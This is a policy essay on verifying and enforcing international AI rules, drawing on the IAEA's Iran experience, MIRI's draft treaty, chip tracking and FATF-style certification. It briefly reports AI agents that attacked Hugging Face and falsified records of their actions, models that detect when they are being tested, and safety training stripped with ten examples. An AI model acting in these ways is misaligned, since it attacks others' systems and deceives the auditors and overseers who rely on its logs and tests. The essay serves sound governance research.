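Iran is a more complicated case, because inspectors had monitored it for decades before war interrupted their work. The agency had spent years asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

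Inspectors regained some access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and Newsday reported that by the following February inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once, except for an unfinished power plant. But Iran never let them into the bombed sites, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board demanded a full account of its uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

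Since then inspectors have reached only the power station at Bushehr, in June and again in September. A memorandum between Washington and Tehran in June seemed to offer more access. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi said the memorandum gave his inspectors access, two days after Iran's deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi had said there were no plans to grant any. The fighting soon resumed, and in October the inspectors were still waiting to return. In November Gharibabadi said that the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. The agency aims to notice the loss of one bomb's worth of material within a month, but the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat quotes Grossi as saying that it lost track of Iran's enriched uranium about 18 months ago.

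Iran rejects the blame. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), argued that safe access is "materially impossible" under the threat of attack and that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend an obligation in such conditions. He also argued that the agency had stopped inspecting first and said it has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

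The argument from war has some force for the bombed sites. It does not explain why Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, or the unanswered questions about undeclared sites that led to the finding of non-compliance before the first strike. Najafi also said that Iran had never suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. As for the missing gram, the Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance, whether or not they can prove diversion, and the IAEA can't tell whether any uranium is missing if it can't inspect it.

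The Board took 15 months to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which the Statute requires after a finding of non-compliance. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments that proposed the referral (the United States, the UK, France and Germany) called reporting mandatory but admitted that the Board had repeatedly put it off to give Iran time. So the Statute's "shall report" lets the Board's members choose the timing on political grounds. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches how to prevent wars, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can block any action by the Security Council, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

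The same procedure had worked better before. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, Russia and China voted in favour, and the Security Council imposed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In the 2015 deal that followed, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and accepted unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran then broke its limits. The Statute was the same in 2006 and 2026, but enforcement worked only while the great powers agreed.

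The heaviest penalty on Iran by far was the military strikes by two governments acting outside the UN system, which left inspectors without most of what they had known about its nuclear programme. The agency's General Conference had resolved decades earlier that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and the Statute, but the agency could not stop the United States from bombing or Iran from shutting inspectors out. Another government might conclude that declaring a site to inspectors could make it a target. If many governments draw that conclusion, future declarations will be less honest, though it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

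### Promoting and policing

The Statute gives the agency two purposes. It must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and it must ensure, as far as it can, that the help it gives is not used for military purposes. These began as a bargain in which states would accept inspection in return for nuclear materials, equipment and training, which is why the agency's own penalties mostly consist of withdrawing help.

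Grossi performed both roles in a single speech to the UN General Assembly in October 2026. He said nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, partly because of AI data centres, and called nuclear power "safer than every other option" except solar energy, which he described as equally safe. He also reported on Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to Associated Press' *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026).

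The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and inspects its use, and critics worry that a promoter will go easy on its customers. The United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely for this reason and gave regulation to a separate body. There is little evidence that promotion has softened the IAEA's safeguards work. The agency told its members in 2011 that Syria had very likely built a secret reactor, and its reports on Iran have been blunt. The conflict of interest seems more troubling for safety, where the IAEA both sets the standards and tells governments how safe the industry is. However, many developing countries joined for the technical help, and an agency that only carried out inspections would have had less to offer them.

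Grossi doubts that anyone could govern AI globally. "I am not a great supporter of what some call AI governance," he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in an interview published on 7 July 2026, during the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He thought it almost impossible to keep up with what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all that "in one bag" and pretend to govern it. Because the interview was published in Russian by a state agency, his exact wording is somewhat uncertain. The agency also wrote in its headline that he opposed "global control" of AI, which goes further than the remarks it quoted.

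He objected to a single worldwide system but wanted some common criteria. He also thought it very important to work with the leading companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", as his agency does with Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation. But Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, and Russia is one of the five powers that choose which of their facilities the agency may inspect. An AI regulator on that model would see only what the leading countries and their companies were willing to show it.

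## A treaty inspectorate for AI

The IAEA is most effective when it measures a physical material. A finished AI model is a computer file, so people who want a similar agency for AI usually propose monitoring the chips used to produce the models.

### Why chips take the place of uranium

Companies train leading AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that the chips perform. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the training run or a ban on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that such a rule also has to specify the types of chip that inspectors must track.

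Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons for controlling compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count operations. The count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that governments often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained it, which may be too late.

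Very few companies can make AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that relies on this. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Belfield compares this with the nuclear industry, where each of the sensitive goods whose export the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in chip production have between one and three.

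### What inspectors would look at

A chip register would serve the same purpose as a state's declaration of nuclear material. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip an identity number and having makers and sellers report every transfer. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips in person. They might check others remotely by sending each chip a coded request and timing the reply, which would arrive slightly late if the chip had been smuggled abroad.

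*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers checks that would help the United States enforce its own export controls and might later serve a treaty. It rates visits to data centres as an established but invasive method. Remote video inspection is less mature, but intrusive only during setup. A newer idea is to ask buyers at short notice to return a particular chip, which they could not do if they had secretly resold it.

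Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, but they can't see whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one for its users, called inference, because both use the same hardware. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much more data to pass between chips, so inspectors could insist on connections slow enough to allow only inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can compare it with the operator's account. They could also rerun some of the jobs an operator has declared and check whether the results match.

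Records of training runs would show how a company had built a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks in which inspectors would search the code and data for forbidden methods. If a treaty limited training on AI-generated text, for example, they could run software that detects such text. These checks might also expose secret research done elsewhere, because a cheat who had developed a new method on a few hidden chips would still want a large, monitored cluster for the final run.

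Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods for how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would be far more convincing, but they might take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. For the next few years, an inspectorate would therefore rely mostly on human inspectors visiting sites.

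### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed design so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence could well wipe out humanity and that nobody is on track to make it safe, so their treaty would stop everyone from building it, possibly for decades.

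The treaty would have two organs, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General to run the Technical Body. The Director-General would serve a four-year term, which the Council could renew once or cut short. The Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate monitoring and propose technical rules. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto any decision of the Technical Body.

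Other states could join, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members. The United States and China could each block anything they disliked, whereas the IAEA is much more equal because its Board has no vetoes. The two could also amend the treaty between themselves and bind all members to the change, which would make the Council a supranational authority for everyone else. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and allows the rules to change quickly.

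The main rules depend on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved methods, and only after American and Chinese inspectors on site consent in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

For a run in the middle band, a company would have to show the Technical Body its code and data and estimate the compute in advance. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model and halt the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. The ban would start below the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download, such as V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep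 using such models, since Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop them.

To enforce the thresholds, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would then have to move the chips into declared buildings or monitor them where they were. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would have continuous access, and if they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

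The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover new training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would class each kind of research as controlled or banned. Members would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors from the two countries would work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. They cite as precedent a 1946 American law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it.

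The design seems weakest when one of the two main members suspects the other. A member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. But the Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft reverses that default and relies instead on each country's satellites and spies, and on asylum for whistleblowers.

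A violator on the Council could also veto any penalty, whether extra monitoring, an order to give up chips or a call for sanctions. The treaty would still let any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The member would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time was short, publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. The Council would review the action afterwards.

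Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. But those strikes left the IAEA unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A threat by the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres might not be believable, and it would be extremely dangerous if it were.

Leaving the treaty would also be hard. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three for the NPT, and let the other members remove or disable its large clusters before it left. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea.

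The Technical Body could propose new definitions and thresholds, subject to a veto. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change a threshold, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the limits on research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. All members would meet every three years to review the treaty.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

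Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, finished his proposal in September 2024 and put it online in July 2025. He wants frontier AI development to continue under supervision. Like the IAEA with nuclear technology, his International AI Agency would spread the benefits of AI and check that people develop it safely. A Secure Chips Agreement would serve as the counterpart to the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

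| | MIRI's draft | Belfield's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First members | The United States and China | The United States and its allies, probably without China |
| Who decides | The two Council members, by consensus | Left open; the agency would grow out of national AI safety institutes and summits |
| Training threshold | Monitoring from 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ FLOP |
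| Inspections | Continuous monitoring of every cluster above 16 chips | Remote checks, then spot checks at the largest data centres |
| Limits on research | Some research controlled, some banned | None |
| Main penalty | Sanctions, sabotage or military force | Loss of access to advanced chips |
| Changing the rules | The Council, or the Director-General for 30 days | Gradual agreement on common standards |

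Under Belfield's plan, national institutes would test new models, compare methods and agree common standards. The agency would then check that companies followed them, first by reading what they publish, later through remote monitoring, and finally by inspecting data centres. He points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding. He thinks China is unlikely to join because of general hostility, its objections to American export controls, and Western fears of spying.

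The chip agreement has an advantage over the NPT, because a country found in violation can be penalized without a Security Council vote. It works best against a country that can't make its own chips, and Belfield argues that hoarding them would not help for long because they soon fall behind newer ones. The agreement raises L, the loss from being caught, in the inequality from "The argument for giving an international body control". But it gives the members no assurance about China, the country Americans cite as their reason to race.

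Events have also undermined Belfield's first step, national regulation. He built on an American executive order that required companies to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), the United States has since withdrawn from joint testing with other countries' institutes.

### How small a cluster inspectors must find

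A threshold works only if inspectors can find every cluster that could cross it before it does so. The time a cluster needs is

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time in use)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A company that keeps 1,000 of them busy half the time averages 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reaches 10²⁴ operations in two million seconds, or about 23 days. Scher and colleagues give 11.7 days for the same number of chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast.

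The first two columns of times below use the slower speed. The last column shows how easy Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a cluster of that size.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | Poor without domestic police work |
| 100 | 231 days | 63 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years | Unclear |
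| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 231 days | Good |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Very good |

By the same formula, a cheat willing to take a year would need about 63 chips to reach 10²⁴ and about 6,300 to reach 10²⁶. To enforce Belfield's threshold, inspectors would therefore need to find clusters of several thousand chips, which satellite images and electricity records would probably reveal. Enforcing MIRI's would mean finding a few dozen chips, which could sit in an ordinary building. This is a strong practical argument for a high threshold, but it does not establish whether a model below that threshold would be safe.

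Inspectors would know where large clusters are but have little time to react. An operator with 100,000 chips could cross MIRI's limit in an afternoon. The IAEA's one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium would be far too slow, so MIRI wants continuous monitoring.

Better algorithms make both tasks harder. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵. To hold abilities at the original level, the treaty would have to lower its limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The patient cheat would then need only two or three chips instead of 63, too few for any inspectorate to have a hope of finding them.

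Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. MIRI's plan therefore depends on its research ban, without which the thresholds would stop working within a few years. It is doubtful that the ban would hold, because a few people with ordinary computers can test new ideas, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small projects would be hard to detect.

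Belfield would move his threshold in the other direction. He expects it to rise so that it always covers only a few of the largest models, and he acknowledges that big gains in algorithms would weaken the case for his institutions. The two designs assume different dangers. A rising threshold makes sense if the main risk comes from the first models to reach an ability nobody has prepared for, since older abilities can then be left alone. But if some fixed level of ability is dangerous, a rising threshold will eventually exempt models that have it.

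### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

The IAEA's accounting formula works fairly well for new chips. MIRI's draft even counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

The difficulty is counting the chips that states already have. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That range of 900,000 chips is more than 14,000 times the 63 that a patient cheat would need. By contrast, the IAEA knew Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to within a few kilograms before the 2025 strikes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes one smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days. The uncertainty should shrink with time, because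 AI chips usually last only a few years, but only if states track all the new ones.

Finished models are harder still to account for, because the accounting formula assumes that nobody can duplicate the material. Anyone who downloads a model can copy it at almost no cost and change it with very little compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Inspectors would not detect such a change by using a compute threshold or visiting a data centre.

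Belfield answers the objection that AI is "intangible" by arguing that although the model file is intangible, making it requires huge and costly equipment. If past trends continue, by 2030 the largest training run will use 10,000 times as much compute as the one behind OpenAI's GPT-4, on tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips with a five-gigawatt power supply. This is a good reply for frontier training. An inspectorate could therefore delay the arrival of a dangerous model, but could do little about one that had already leaked.

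Inspectors also need more skill to judge a model than to count equipment. Rost points out that an IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being as capable as the people who run the plant. Tests of an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often tell when they are being tested. Compute thresholds get around this difficulty by letting inspectors count chips instead of testing models. But as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models under the same threshold, so someone still has to test models to decide where the new limit should be.

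MIRI's plan has a related weakness. Scher and colleagues write that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much. That judgment looks less safe now that Britain's AI Security Institute thinks self-improving AI is much closer. The old models that MIRI would allow to keep running might then do the research its treaty forbids, and Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than those in their draft.

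Some critics say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield sees a remarkable degree of agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects tests of new models to settle much of the remaining disagreement. Testing has probably helped, but the American government opposes international control mostly because it objects to foreign influence, and better tests would not change that.

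Others say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and spotting violations. The agency's record supports him on declared material but supports the critics on hidden programmes. With thresholds as low as MIRI's, AI inspectors would mainly be looking for hidden clusters.

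### Auditors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that, despite these difficulties, a treaty does not have to wait for better technology. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, published the essay in AI Frontiers in August, a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

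Their proposal, "whole-lab inspection", would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres and question staff. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what each chip was doing, but they couldn't change anything. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so giving inspectors access would mostly mean handing over passwords. Inspectors might use AI to search the logs for suspicious activity.

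People with that much access could enforce subtler rules than a compute threshold. For example, they could see whether a company was letting AI agents run research on their own, how much compute it gave them, and which abilities it was training into a model. This would help with the problem of old models doing new research. Such inspections would need no new invention. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

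They answer the worry that inspection would expose trade secrets by saying there is little left to protect. Staff change jobs, companies publish research, and a determined state can bribe insiders or hack its way in. This is probably true of many ideas, but a standing right to read a rival's code would still make copying easier and more complete. If AI companies could keep no secrets from foreign states, Washington would also have less reason to fear inspection than it appears to have.

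To find projects outside the companies, Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that inspectors can see, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This could reveal a large secret data centre but is much less likely to reveal a few dozen chips, or a few thousand smuggled ones. Whole-lab inspection makes cheating inside a known company very risky, but it therefore suits a slowdown at the frontier better than a ban that has to reach every small cluster. Each rival would send its own inspectors instead of relying on the neutral body that many supporters of an AI agency want.

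Choussat and Khoja think only political will is missing. Talks between the United States and China have so far been about smaller steps. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). He and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency notification system in September, but it was not yet working. MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty has six stages, with such hotlines in the second and limits on training in the third.

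Researchers are ahead of their governments on verification. American and Chinese authors argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. They published the paper on 24 November, the same month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work in practice.

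## Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

An AI inspectorate can work only if American and Chinese companies admit foreign inspectors. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford University, instead proposes an international body that would check whether each country's laws meet a common standard, leaving national regulators to oversee companies. Its members would refuse to trade AI technology with countries that fail. Trager (2026) made the case in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, updating a longer plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

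### How certification would work

Governments would create the body with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. Trager thinks this could be done in months, since no parliament would have to ratify a treaty. The members would then agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

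In a more specific 2023 proposal, Trager and colleagues suggested that the standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence. A company would need one to train a model using more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the data, methods and chips in advance. It would need another to operate as a large AI developer at all. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and would have to turn away unlicensed customers. A national regulator would decide each case and the international body would judge the regulator, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above the same threshold.

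The international body could easily check whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public. Trager points out that nobody would have to visit California to learn whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. A country without enough experts could ask the body to monitor its companies, but its own government would still impose any penalties.

Members could refuse to import AI products whose supply chains run through a country that fails certification, and refuse to sell that country advanced chips, cloud computing or the best models. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan chip-making materials. Countries that comply would get better access to models, computing power and trade deals, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's summary of the essay, *"Сив списък"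 за AI като при прането на пари* ("A 'grey list' for AI, as with money laundering").

The trade penalty is meant to persuade states to take part. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Trager co-wrote, lists getting them to do so among the main problems. A state that punishes a violator usually loses some trade, so each would rather leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with a violator would lose its own certificate.

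The size of the penalty depends on how much trade the members control. Suppose that meeting the standard costs a country 4 units a year and that losing all its foreign trade in AI would cost it 10. If the loss from failing is proportional to the members' share of that trade, the country complies when their share is at least 40%. Each new member raises the share for everyone else. But if members account for 80% of the trade and a market worth 50% leaves, their share falls to 30% and the country no longer has a reason to comply. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade of this kind.

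Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that most treaties fail to achieve their aims, but that those with trade or finance provisions do much better. This is encouraging, though the provisions may not be the cause, since governments may put them into the treaties they care most about.

The plan would appeal to the leading AI countries mainly because foreign officials would not see their companies' code. Two of the twelve people who wrote the 2023 plan worked at Microsoft, which has the same interest in secrecy. Secrecy would still cause trouble when the body sets its standards. If a company found a way to train models ten times more efficiently, the licensing threshold ought to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but explaining why would reveal the discovery to its rivals. A government could recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons, as spy agencies sometimes share findings without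 naming their sources, but other members would then have to trust that the change was justified.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Trager's main model is the FATF, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40 and includes every major financial centre. About 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

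In the FATF's peer reviews, experts from other countries examine whether a government has the required laws, and then whether those laws achieve 11 "immediate outcomes". A country with serious failings may go on the grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Governments on this list have committed to fix the problems by agreed deadlines, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The worst cases go on the black list, which has long included Iran and North Korea. The FATF requires its members to apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries.

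Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left the grey list in October 2025 after completing their plans, according to FATF (2025). The FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026, according to FATF (2026), and removed Algeria and Namibia in June after successful visits, according to another FATF (2026) summary. It also publicly warns countries that move slowly. *International cooperation*, a page by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reports that the FATF expressed "significant concern" about Vietnam's pace and would consider further steps.

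Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer could be fined billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so banks often find it cheaper to stop doing business with a listed country. The FATF does not ask them to do this to grey-listed countries, but those countries' costs still rise and investment in them still falls.

Two studies suggest that a list with no formal penalty attached can cost a country a lot. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. That estimate is very large, and I expect some of it reflects other troubles, since countries are often listed when much else is going wrong. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook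 and Kimmo Soramäki, in a 2016 study of payments over the SWIFT banking network, found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change.

Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control (*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, 2026). Wagman argues that nuclear weapons were state programmes with facilities that outsiders could identify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure all over the world. Wagman calls the FATF "far from perfect" but credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty-making.

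The FATF can also act fast. Trager notes that it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it was already twelve years old by then, and had published its first blacklist only in 2000. Governments might well set up an AI body within months and then wait years before anyone feared its list. Banks obey the FATF largely because American regulators can fine them and cut them off from the dollar. An AI list would need governments that were just as willing to punish chip sellers and cloud companies, and the most important of them, the United States, currently opposes international control of AI.

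### Planes and ships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are UN agencies that audit states in a similar way, but they seldom impose penalties and leave other states to decide whether to impose them.

| Body | What it judges | Who makes failure costly |
|---|---|---|
| FATF | Laws against money laundering, and their results | Banks, and the regulators that can fine them |
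| ICAO | A state's supervision of its airlines and airports | Other states, which can bar its airlines |
| IMO | A state's compliance with shipping rules | Other states' ports, which can detain its ships or turn them away |
| Trager's AI body | A state's AI laws | Members, by refusing imports and exports |

ICAO publishes how well each state complies with its standards. The American aviation regulator also assesses foreign governments itself, and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if their government falls short. China and the EU have related rules. ICAO itself mostly helps states fix their problems. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved the problem.

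The IMO, where the shipping industry has considerable influence, also has no enforcement powers. Its audits still matter because ships from a state with a bad record may face costly inspections and delays abroad.

Both systems are easier to enforce because planes land and ships dock, so a foreign official can stop them. An AI model can arrive over the internet or inside another product. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. They describe how the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable timber, tracks wood from one certified firm to the next because nobody can tell certified planks from others by looking. An app built on a downloaded model would need similar records, but its developer could easily omit the model's origin, so the ban on imports looks much weaker than the ban on exporting chips.

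### Laws that nobody applies

A government can pass the right law and then ignore it, so anyone who checks only the statute can wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. The United States did something close to this in the FATF's own field. FATF reviewers had criticised it for letting people hide behind anonymous companies, and in 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

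Trager's example of reading American laws from a distance is open to the same objection. The 2023 plan is stronger here, because the body would also judge whether a country can reliably enforce its rules. The FATF's latest round of reviews, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, likewise puts more emphasis on results. Reviewers of money-laundering controls can count prosecutions and seized assets, but a good AI regulator's main result would be accidents that did not happen. Reviewers could count the tests it had run and the licences it had refused, but a lenient regulator could produce respectable numbers too.

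Trager proposes getting information from the companies that rent out computing power. They would look for breaches on their systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious transactions. Since every member country would impose the same duty, no provider would lose customers by complying. This could work for developers that rent chips, but it works less well for Google or Meta, which train models in their own data centres and would be reporting on themselves. Logs are also imperfect evidence. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, falsified the records of their actions.

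The design offers no protection against a government that itself breaks the rules. The 2023 plan excludes military and intelligence uses, and Trager accepts that certification could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections, which would require something like the treaty inspectorate. Trager presents the certifying body as groundwork for such a treaty.

### Who holds the leverage

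Only a few countries make things AI developers can't do without, so only a few could impose the export penalty. The United States and China own more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Actualno. A ban would threaten them least, and they would gain the most from ignoring the rules.

The US government can already act alone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government, not for technical or business reasons. Users in other countries had no say. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade, because China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A government with that much power has little reason to let a committee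 decide how to use it.

Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. They would still have to meet the standards, but either could block its own listing unless the rules barred countries from voting on their own cases. The FATF, which also decides by consensus, has grey-listed some of its own members, including South Africa and Türkiye, but never the United States or China.

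Other designs favour the leading countries more openly. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes peer review in the style of the FATF. States would get votes in proportion to the number of leading AI companies they host, with a minimum of one each, and non-state members would hold a third of all votes. At a G7 summit in 2026, AI company heads called for "a U.S.-led standards body". Brookings, another American think tank, advised governments to accept the offer but make the standards enforceable.

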